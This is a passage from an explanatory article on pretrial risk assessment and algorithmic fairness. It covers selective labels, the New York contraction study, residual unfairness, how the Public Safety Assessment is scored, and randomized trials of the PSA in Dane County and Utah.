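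Most of the disagreements involve Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or Native American people. Records for Black and white people are usually accurate. Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern among people with more than one arrest record in San Francisco. On average, people recorded as Black at least once had that label on 98 percent of their records. People recorded as Hispanic at least once had that label on only 48 percent of their records and were listed as white on 36 percent.

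Comparing Black defendants with everyone else is more reliable than comparing smaller groups. In a Black–white comparison, the "white" group may include many Hispanic people in one county and few in another. Results for Hispanic defendants are even less reliable, because the label may depend on which officer filled in the form.

### Missed court dates

Courts can usually tell whether someone failed to appear at a hearing, but most people who miss one haven't fled, as the 2009 federal sample showed. Bao and colleagues cite surveys in which people said they missed court because of work, scheduling or transportation, problems that are more common among poorer people and vary by race.

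Suppose 3 percent of the defendants in each of two groups flee, and another 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other miss court because they missed a bus. The recorded rates of failure to appear would be 13 and 23 percent. A model trained on these records would mostly predict transportation problems, and a judge who read its score as a risk of flight might jail someone who only needed a ride to court.

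A yes-or-no column also doesn't record how many hearings each person had. Someone with a 3 percent chance of missing each hearing has a 9 percent chance of missing at least one of three, but a 26 percent chance of missing at least one of ten. People with longer cases can therefore look less reliable even if they are equally likely to attend each hearing. The Public Safety Assessment uses past failures to appear as inputs, so missing one hearing because of a missed bus can raise a person's score the next time police arrest them.

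## Missing outcomes for people held in jail

Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so even perfect arrest records would not solve the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, explains that this makes predictive models hard to evaluate because the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

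In the 2009 SCPS sample, outcomes are missing for 38 percent of felony defendants because they were held in jail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, some defendants stay in jail only because they can't raise the money for bail, so whose outcomes are missing depends partly on wealth, which most of these files don't record.

### How selection changes the error rates

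Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each and are identical in every relevant way. An instrument labels half of each group high risk and the other half low risk. If everyone were released, 40 percent of the high-risk half and 10 percent of the low-risk half would be arrested again.

Judges release everyone labeled low risk. Of the people labeled high risk, they release three-quarters in group A and half in group B, choosing them at random.

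| | A, everyone | A, released | B, everyone | B, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 875 | 1,000 | 750 |
| High risk, event | 200 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| High risk, no event | 300 | 225 | 300 | 150 |
| Low risk, event | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Low risk, no event | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Base rate | 25% | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 33% | 40% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 25% | 20% | 33% |
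| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share labeled high risk | 50% | 43% | 50% | 33% |

The instrument treats the two groups identically, but a researcher who has data only on released defendants will conclude that it wrongly flags members of group A more often and is too lenient with group B. This happens because the judges' harshness toward group B removes many of that group's false positives from the data.

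The positive predictive value is still correct, but only because the judges chose at random among people with the same label. Real judges may know things that aren't in the file, such as the strength of the evidence. Suppose 140 of the 250 people they jail in group B would have had the event, instead of 100. The 250 released people with a high-risk label then have only 60 events, so the positive predictive value appears to be 24 percent and the instrument seems to exaggerate group B's risk when it doesn't.

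The statistical parity difference doesn't use outcomes, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves it out of its analysis for this reason. Missing outcomes don't affect the measure as long as the file has a row for every defendant. In the example, the difference is zero among all 2,000 people but 10 percentage points among those released. A benchmark made up of released defendants, as the Bail graph supposedly is, would therefore get this measure wrong for the people a bail judge sees.

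### Testing a model against New York's judges

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model would choose better than a judge. If the model would release someone whom the judge jailed, the data can't show whether that was a good idea. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to solve this for New York City. (Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had also worked on the theorem about incompatible fairness conditions.)

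"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" analyzes 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide on pretrial release, with 203,338 of them set aside for a final test. Judges released about 74 percent of defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed court. The model mainly predicted failure to appear, the only risk that New York judges were supposed to consider.

The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts people with a few yes-or-no questions, and each new tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex. The model was trained only on released defendants, then predicted risk for all defendants. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants it ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

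This suggests that judges make avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't show what a different rule would achieve. To estimate that, the researchers used a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The following example uses two invented judges who each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 150 |
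| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 riskiest according to the model | 800 | 130 |

Contraction uses only the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are all known, so the method doesn't require guessing what anyone held in jail would have done. The model picks 100 of the 900 to jail. If 50 of those 100 missed court, removing all 100 leaves 800 people, of whom 130 missed court. That is 20 fewer than under the strict judge, who also released 800 people.

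Kleinberg and colleagues grouped New York's judges by leniency and compared them within the same court at about the same time. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from all parts of the model's risk ranking, including people with quite low predicted risk, rather than only from the next-riskiest. Using the model's ranking to choose the same number of additional detainees could have prevented more missed court dates.

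The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model re-ranks all defendants and releases those it rates safest. This policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without changing the share jailed, or reduce the share jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, but Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime.

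### The racial results

A model that doesn't use race can still result in jail for a larger share of one group. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared several versions of the release rule, all with the same overall release rate.

| Release rule | Change in missed court dates | Black share of people jailed | Hispanic share of people jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
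| Model, with the judges' racial shares | −24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model, with equal release rates for all groups | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

Without any constraint, the model slightly increased the Black share of the jail population. The claim that it could reduce racial disparities depends on a rule that equalizes release rates, which reduces the improvement by less than two percentage points. Such a rule needs separate risk thresholds, which raise the legal problem that Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe. The reduction is small partly because the comparison is with judges, whose ranking could be much better.

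### The check on the federal survey

Because New York's rule is unusual, the researchers repeated the simulation on SCPS, using 151,461 felony defendants from 1990 to 2009. In the simulation, using the model reduced crime by about 19 percent when the release rate matched the judges', and reduced the number of people jailed by about a quarter when the crime rate matched the judges'.

These gains are smaller and less certain than the ones from New York. SCPS doesn't identify the judge in each case, so contraction by judge isn't possible, and the result depends on assumed values for the missing outcomes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had also advised against this kind of use. The check shows that a similar pattern of predictions and releases exists outside New York, but not that other counties would have had less crime if they had used the model.

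### What the gains depend on

Contraction assumes that judges see similar defendants and that a given defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him. Studies of discrimination that compare judges also require the first assumption. The second would fail if lenient judges also set easier conditions of release, such as fewer check-ins.

The method can also show what would happen if a court jailed more of the people whom lenient judges release, but not if it released people whom even lenient judges jail. The 41.9 percent reduction in jailing requires releasing people in the second group. Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in outcomes for the people the model would newly release, using released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed some of these people for good reasons that the file doesn't show, the simulation understates the crime they would have committed.

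*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections for selective samples often fail even when the data include everything the judge knew. If every judge jails people with a certain kind of record, the data contain no outcomes for released people with that record. A model will still score these people by extending patterns from people who are less like them. The paper proposes that researchers treat the judges' agreement as evidence and fill in a bad outcome for such people. This makes sense if the judges agree because they are experts, but if they agree because of a shared prejudice, it copies that prejudice into the labels.

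Later work on New York makes a weaker claim that needs fewer assumptions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The figure is a minimum, so the other judges may not predict well either. It supports the finding that judges make predictable errors, but is little evidence of how much a particular model would improve on them.

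A policy change can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses without requiring bail. Total hours in detention fell by 43 percent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. For this group, the outcomes hidden by detention were mostly harmless. The program didn't cover serious charges such as robbery, so its results can't be assumed to hold for defendants facing them.

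### Adjusting a model on selected data

Many fairness methods change a model until its error rates match across groups in the available data. In the invented example, the false positive rates among released defendants are 33 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B. A researcher can raise group B's rate to 33 percent by randomly choosing one in nine of the group's people labeled low risk and relabeling them as high risk.

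But among all defendants, the rate is still 40 percent in group A and has risen from 40 to 47 percent in group B. The instrument was fair by this measure before the adjustment, and it now wrongly flags more people in the group that the judges already treated more harshly.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this leftover gap residual unfairness. Once the rates among released people are equal, the gap among all defendants is

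(B's rate among everyone − B's rate among released) − (A's rate among everyone − A's rate among released).

In the example, this is (46.7 − 33.3) − (40 − 33.3), or about 7 points. Kallus and Zhou proved that the gap always disadvantages the group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged, under certain conditions on how much "benefit of the doubt" each group received. If judges released harmless members of group A even when they looked risky on paper, but released members of group B only when they looked very safe, the data make group B look safer than it is. A threshold that seems fair in those data will be too strict for group B as a whole.

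They showed the same effect in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, where the adjusted rule was always harsher than necessary on the disadvantaged group. Their test on real data used police stops in New York City instead of bail. They trained a model to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon was innocent, and adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11 percent of innocent people in every group. They then estimated that if police used it on the city's whole population, it would still target 11 percent of innocent white people, but 14 percent of innocent Black people, 15 percent of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20 percent of innocent white Hispanic people. A stricter adjustment, which also equalized the rate at which the model missed people with weapons, narrowed these differences but did not remove them.

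To get those figures, Kallus and Zhou corrected for where police made stops and for the race of the people stopped, but they made the strong assumption that biased policing affected nothing else in the records. The direction of the effect is therefore more convincing than its exact size.

They also propose a remedy, which is to count each person in the data more heavily if similar people are usually missing:

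weight = 1 ÷ P(released | recorded characteristics, group).

Half of group B's high-risk people were released, so each released person counts twice. The 150 false positives become 300, the 450 true negatives stay the same, and the false positive rate is again 300/750, or 40 percent. The remedy works here because release was random among people with the same label. Kallus and Zhou consider this kind of assumption reasonable in many settings, since decision-makers cannot see the outcome in advance. It seems doubtful for bail, because a judge can use information missing from the dataset, such as the defendant's appearance in court, a lawyer's arguments or a police report. The remedy also requires some information about the people in jail, which a file of only released defendants lacks.

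### Bounds instead of single estimates

Instead of guessing the missing outcomes, a researcher can calculate the range of possible results. In the example, 250 members of group B are in jail, all with high-risk labels. If all of them would have had the event, the group's actual false positive rate is 150/600, or 25 percent. If none would have, it is 400/850, or 47 percent. For group A, the same calculation gives a range of 33 to 44 percent.

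The false positive rate in group B could therefore be anywhere from 19 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than in group A, so the data are not enough to determine which group has the higher rate.

The range narrows if we assume, perhaps reasonably, that people in jail are at least as risky as released people with the same label. Group B's rate is then between 25 and 40 percent, and group A's is between 33 and 40 percent. Group B's rate could still be anywhere from 15 points lower than group A's to 7 points higher, so we don't know which group's rate is higher. A paper that reports a gap of a few points from released defendants alone usually claims far more precision than this.

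Recent work extends the approach from one instrument to many. Models with nearly the same accuracy can treat particular people and groups quite differently. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a method for finding the range of possible disparities among such models. In 2025, Rambachan and colleagues published a general framework for bounding a model's performance under different assumptions about who is missing.

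*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (June 2026) applies bounds to the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. With complete data, this tradeoff is a curve showing the smallest possible gap between groups at each level of accuracy, but missing outcomes widen the curve into a band. The paper gives the narrowest band that the data and assumptions justify, along with statistical tests of whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists. The tests could matter in court, where a company might have to show that it had no fairer alternative. The software and the applications to real data were still in development when the paper came out.

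Other researchers aim for a single estimate but try to correct its error. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers a lender or employer who makes decisions repeatedly and sees outcomes only for the people accepted. It proves that simple solutions don't guarantee fairness. Its own method splits the true gap into the gap among accepted people and the error in predicting everyone else's outcomes. That error still has to be estimated or limited, so the method needs assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing.

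Few benchmark papers could use any of these methods, because the files often lack the necessary data. A file should at least include the people who stayed in jail, with their inputs and a column that marks their outcomes as unknown. Contraction also requires an identifier for each judge. Without these data, a benchmark can test only how well a model predicts the behavior of people whom judges released, which is a different and easier task than deciding whom to release.

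### Less time in which to be rearrested

Some files record outcomes for everyone over the same fixed period, whether or not they were in jail. This avoids missing outcomes, but the recorded outcome is misleading for anyone who spent part of that period in jail.

Suppose everyone has a 2 percent chance of a new arrest in each month they are free and no chance while in jail. Over two years, someone who is free throughout has a 38 percent chance of at least one new arrest, while someone who spends six of those months in jail has a 30 percent chance. If one group spends more time in jail, before trial or as a sentence, it will have a lower recorded recidivism rate than another group that behaves the same way when free. A model trained on the file will predict lower risk for the first group.

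A researcher can correct for this if the file records the dates each person entered and left custody. They can calculate new arrests per month of freedom or use a survival model that doesn't count time in jail. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022), for example, records how long each person spent in the community both before and after the case ended. Most people in that study spent less than a day in jail before trial, so the correction would matter only for a minority.

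For the COMPAS file, ProPublica instead required two years outside jail and prison, but only for people with no new offense. Someone screened in June 2013 has 34 months of records. If he spent a year of that time in jail, he was free for only 22 months, so he drops out of the file if he had no new offense but stays in if he was arrested again within two years. Barenstein's correction for the missing cutoff doesn't remove this bias, although his test of an earlier cutoff suggests that the effect is modest.

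SCPS has a similar fault because its "released" defendants include people who first spent weeks in jail. Two defendants with equally long cases can therefore spend very different amounts of time out of jail, where they could be rearrested.

### Detention changes what happens later

Time in jail can also change how a person behaves after release or how the case ends. Outcomes recorded over a fixed follow-up period then reflect the effects of detention as well as the person's original risk.

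*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) estimates these effects in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade by comparing lenient and strict judges, as in the study of racial bias in the same two courts. It counts people as released if they got out within three days of the bail hearing. The estimates apply only to marginal defendants, whom some judges would release and others would detain.

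| Outcome | Approximate effect of detention, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conviction | +14 |
| Missed court date | −16 |
| New arrest before the case ended | −19 |
| New arrest after the case ended | +12 |
| Formal employment three to four years later | −9 |

The rise in convictions comes mainly from guilty pleas. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that people in jail have less bargaining power because pleading guilty may be the fastest way to get out. Detention prevents some new arrests while the case is open but leads to more afterward, and its net effect on crime is indistinguishable from zero. The balance may differ elsewhere. Researchers studying misdemeanor cases in Harris County, Texas, found that defendants held before trial were more likely to commit later crimes.

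The employment effect is large for a population in which few people had formal jobs to begin with. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) uses the earlier estimates to calculate that a defendant held for three days loses an average of $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life, but cautions that the underlying estimates are noisy. More than 40 percent of the people detained in the two cities were never convicted. A benchmark that scores models by accuracy gives the same weight to jailing one of them unnecessarily as to releasing someone who then misses a hearing.

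These effects can also create a difference between groups. If a court jailed an extra 10 percent of one group, and those people resembled the marginal defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, the group's recorded rate of new arrests would fall by about 2 points before trial and rise by about 1 point after trial. A researcher might attribute the resulting difference in base rates to the people in the groups, although the court had caused it.

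Judges in Broward County used COMPAS scores in pretrial release decisions, so the scores may have affected who was detained. If a high score made detention more likely, it also reduced the chance of an arrest in the following months and may have raised it later. ProPublica's two-year outcome combines both periods, so the file can't show how often people with high scores would have been arrested again if the court had never seen the scores.

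## What happened when courts used risk scores

A fairness measure calculated on a dataset treats the risk score as the decision, but in court a judge reads the score and may ignore it, or follow it for some people and not for others. Suppose a court releases 60 of 100 defendants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. It then adopts an instrument that labels 60 people in each group low risk, so the statistical parity difference is zero. Judges release 54 of the low-risk people in group A but only 45 in group B, along with 12 high-risk people from each group. The court now releases 66 percent of group A and 57 percent of group B, a gap of 9 percentage points that did not exist before it adopted the instrument.

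Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on how well risk instruments predict, whether they predict better than judges, and whether judges decide better with them. An instrument can predict well, and better than judges, but still change nothing because judges often override it. They conclude that instruments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

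### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Some of the best field evidence concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges receive in dozens of American jurisdictions. According to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the foundation built it from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions. Unlike COMPAS, it has a public formula and needs no questionnaire, so a clerk can fill it in from court records. It doesn't use race or sex.

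The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives separate scores for the risk that a defendant will fail to appear, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent offense before the case ends. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points used to calculate the scores.

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | | 2 | |
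| Current charge is violent | | | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | |
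| Older missed court date | 1 | | |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | | 2 | |

The first two totals then become scores from 1 to 6. For failure to appear, 0, 1 and 2 points give scores of 1, 2 and 3, while 3–4 points give a 4, 5–6 points give a 5, and 7 points give a 6. For a new arrest, 0 points give a 1, 1–2 give a 2, 3–4 give a 3, 5–6 give a 4, 7–8 give a 5, and 9 or more give a 6. Four or more points in the last column produce a "violence flag".

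Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. No court has sentenced him to jail before.

| | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | | 2 | |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed court date | 2 | 1 | |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
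| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

Small differences in how officials handled his cases can change his scores a good deal. If prosecutors had dropped the pending charge a week earlier, his new-arrest score would be 3 instead of 5. If police had booked him for robbery instead of shoplifting, he would get the violence flag, but the other two scores would stay the same. His age also affects the result. If he were 23, his new-arrest score would be 4 instead of 5.

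Each jurisdiction writes its own table for turning the scores into recommendations on bail and supervision. This table is now called a Release Conditions Matrix and was formerly called a Decision Making Framework. Two counties can make different recommendations for the same defendant, so a fairness test of the scores doesn't settle whether a county's recommendations are fair.

The PSA's predictions are about as good as those of similar tools. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUROC values from 0.64 to 0.73. *Public safety assessment* (2020), a validation study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found the PSA's accuracy in line with what the field generally accepts. The link between the failure-to-appear score and missed court dates varied by race, but the study concluded that this did not lead to disparate impact.

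### Kentucky's judges and their overrides

Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 the state made judges consider the results and began to recommend lenient bail for people with lower scores. The Intercept (2020), citing research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared because judges had returned to their old habits.

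The effect on who got out of jail was smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4, from 63 to 67 percent. A simulation that replaced the judges with the instrument would have predicted an increase about nine times too large.

Albright used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Kentucky's judges already received each defendant's predicted risk, and the reform added recommendations without changing the predictions. If judges cared only about information, the recommendations should have had no effect. But a lenient recommendation could also protect them from blame, since releasing someone who then commits a crime looks less like a personal mistake when the official advice was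 to release him. Albright found that the recommendations had an effect of their own, which favors the explanation that judges also worried about blame.

Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Omitted variable bias could explain some of this difference, but Black and white defendants with the same scores and recommendations still received unequal bail decisions.

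Virginia had a similar experience when its judges used a risk instrument in sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac of the instrument, which recommended some people for alternatives to prison. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants got longer ones. The instrument's influence also declined over time, which is evidence against the common fear that judges will gradually stop thinking for themselves.

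Some overrides improve decisions, so a rule forbidding them would remove good overrides along with bad ones. Among 62 judges whose overrides Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an out-of-state address is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime.

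### The randomized trial in Dane County

Comparisons over time, like those in Kentucky, can mix the effect of a score with the effects of other changes. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School avoided this with a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the court only if the case number ended in an even digit. The court official then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the county's name for release on recognizance.

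The first year of the trial supplied 1,891 cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that 705 defendants got signature bonds in the group with the PSA and 705 in the group without it, about 75 percent of each, though the makeup of the recipients differed slightly between the groups.

| | Official did not see the PSA | Official saw the PSA |
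|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |
| Decisions that agreed with the PSA | 70% | 76% |

Officials set cash bail more often when the recommendations called for it and less often when they didn't. These two shifts almost canceled out, so the overall rate of cash bail alone would not have revealed them.

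To find out whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels. They count two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or has a new offense, which the data show directly. The other is cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, which nobody can observe. But the share of unnecessary cash bail must equal

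share who would cause no trouble on a signature bond − share who got a signature bond and caused no trouble.

The first term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, in both groups. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's therefore leaves only the second term.

In the first-year data, 52.4 percent of defendants got a signature bond and had no new criminal activity when the official did not see the PSA, compared with 53.1 percent when the official did. Unnecessary cash bail was therefore about 0.7 points less common with the PSA. The share who got a signature bond and then had new criminal activity was 22.4 percent without the PSA and 21.3 percent with it. These two kinds of mistake together fell by less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement for any of the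 three outcomes.

No hearing in the trial left the decision to the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. For missed court dates and new violent offenses, the range still showed that the PSA would have made significantly more mistakes than the officials, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, far more often than officials imposed it on their own. A large language model also did worse than the officials. The model that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated in New York did much better than judges, perhaps because its rules were far more detailed than the PSA's or because New York's judges had more room for improvement.

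Imai and colleagues saw hints in the first-year data that the PSA made officials more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They found little effect on racial differences.

The final results came in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The PSA changed some decisions noticeably. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like the man in the invented example, 45 percent got a signature bond when the official saw the score and 58 percent when the official did not. But 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group and 27 percent in the other group had new criminal activity before their cases ended, a difference that chance can easily explain. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent offenses,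 days in jail before the case ended or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons, both of which they call best guesses. First, the PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores did not miss court much more often than people with low ones. Second, cash bail seemed to deter hardly anyone. They estimate that the type of bail would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions could not have prevented much crime by guiding the choice of bail.

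The trial provides strong evidence, but only about one county. The same officials handled cases with and without the PSA, so they may have applied its logic even in cases where they didn't see it, which would make its effect look smaller. Wisconsin also has no commercial bail bondsmen, so cash bail may work differently there than in states that have them.

### Utah and Indiana

A second trial shows how much the results depend on the court. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges again saw the PSA for a random set of defendants. These judges decided without a hearing and heard nothing from the defendant or a lawyer. They had the charges, a police officer's statement and any criminal history they chose to look up.

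In Utah, the PSA raised the share of people released without cash bail from 18.3 to 23.6 percent. The effect was larger than in Dane County, Wisconsin, perhaps because the Utah judges had so little other information. Still, when the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who saw the recommendation followed it only 28 percent of the time, and judges who didn't see it made the same choice 20 percent of the time. The PSA's recommendations were far more lenient than the Utah judges' decisions but harsher than the Wisconsin officials' decisions, so the same formula pushed the Utah court toward release and had almost no net effect in Dane County.

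Based on the published rates for each type of case, about 17 percent of people in the Utah PSA group and 16 percent in the other group had a new arrest or citation within two years. That difference, too, could be due to chance.

Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to make a broader criticism of risk scores. A score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but the judge also needs to know how bail would change that risk. Two defendants with a 40 percent chance of a new arrest get the same score, even if cash bail would cut one's chance to 10 percent and leave the other's at 40. Bail could even make things worse for some people, for example if they lose a job because they spent a week in jail. Whether judges do better with the PSA therefore depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. In Utah, decisions made with the PSA generally looked better the more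 harm one assumed.

*Improving the Accuracy and Fairness of Pretrial Release Decisions* (Lowder, Ray and Grommon, 2021; ICPSR 37829) contains records from four Indiana counties that tried a different instrument, the Indiana Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, in 2016. The study matched 2,631 defendants who had an assessment with 1,580 from the same year who did not, and with 3,185 from the year before, rather than assigning assessments at random. It was designed to test whether assessments made release decisions more accurate and fairer to racial minorities, and whether judges differed in how they used them.

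The two comparison groups have different weaknesses. People who were not assessed in the pilot year may have differed from those who were, for instance because they left jail too quickly to be assessed. The group from the earlier year avoids this problem, but other changes in the courts between the two years could affect the result. Matching can correct only for differences that appear in the records. The archive's summary describes the study's design but not its findings, and researchers must apply for access to the restricted data.

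Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, already had a risk assessment when it adopted the PSA in 2014. MDRC, a research organization that evaluated the change, notes that its study therefore can't show what happens when a court starts using scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2019 review that pooled 22 observational studies and found lower rates of incarceration and slightly lower recidivism where courts used risk assessments. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the randomized trial in Wisconsin did not show the same benefits.

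### The dispute over using scores at all

Many supporters of risk scores wanted to replace money bail, which keeps people in jail because they are poor. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* describes how cities, counties and states that turned against cash bail often relied more heavily on scores. Supporters also wanted a check on judges. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) discusses Harris County, Texas, where a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the cash-bail system was unconstitutional because judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. A public formula gives two people with the same record the same score, and a defense lawyer can check the arithmetic.

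In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community groups, organized by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, issued a joint statement against pretrial risk scores. They argued that scores based on data from biased policing would reproduce the bias and make it look scientific. They wanted states to end money bail and release most people without relying on such tools. Where places used the tools anyway, the groups said, the tools should recommend only release or a full hearing, never detention. They also said that no one should be detained without a hearing at which a lawyer can challenge the evidence, and that independent researchers should test the tools regularly.

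In February 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute stopped supporting risk assessment tools, which it had promoted for years. It said the tools could no longer be part of its plan for a fair pretrial system, and its reason was much the same as that of the civil rights groups. Under its old name, the Pretrial Services Resource Center, the institute had started the federal survey that became SCPS.

Defenders of the PSA reply that a judge without it still sees the pending charge and the old convictions, and can weigh them more harshly for one defendant than for another. They also point to studies like the Kentucky validation, which found no disparate impact and recommended that local researchers keep testing and refining the tools. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the PSA's use, says it is associated with better pretrial outcomes when courts combine it with other improvements.

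The results behind that last claim are hard to attribute to the score itself, since the other improvements could have produced them. Dane County saw neither the reductions in crime, jail time or racial disparity that supporters promised nor the harm that critics predicted. The critics' objection to the data is strongest where a jurisdiction's table turns a high score directly into detention, and weaker where, as in Utah, the PSA mostly recommends release and judges refuse. Kentucky's overrides are a problem for both sides. The racial gap in how judges followed lenient recommendations came from their discretion, which the score was supposed to limit and which would remain without it.

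### Changes in the law

New Jersey was the largest early adopter of risk scores. Its courts have almost stopped using money bail since January 2017, and judges see a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for people jailed on new charges. The state judiciary reported that the pretrial jail population fell by about 44 percent from the end of 2015 to the end of 2018. But the state also introduced detention hearings, deadlines and supervision at about the same time, so the fall doesn't show how much the PSA contributed.

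Illinois went further in September 2023 and became the first state to end cash bail. Its judges presume that a defendant is eligible for release, and prosecutors who want a defendant detained must ask for a hearing. A court may use a risk assessment, but not as the only reason to detain someone.

In early 2020, New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies without relying mainly on risk scores. According to Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Did Not Increase Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025), the Data Collaborative for Justice studied cases in the suburbs and upstate, comparing rearrests of people whose charges were affected by the law with those of people whose charges were still eligible for bail. It found no overall change in rearrests while cases were pending, though they rose temporarily among a small high-risk group. A model trained on New York City cases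 from 2008 to 2013 would have learned from releases under rules that no longer apply.

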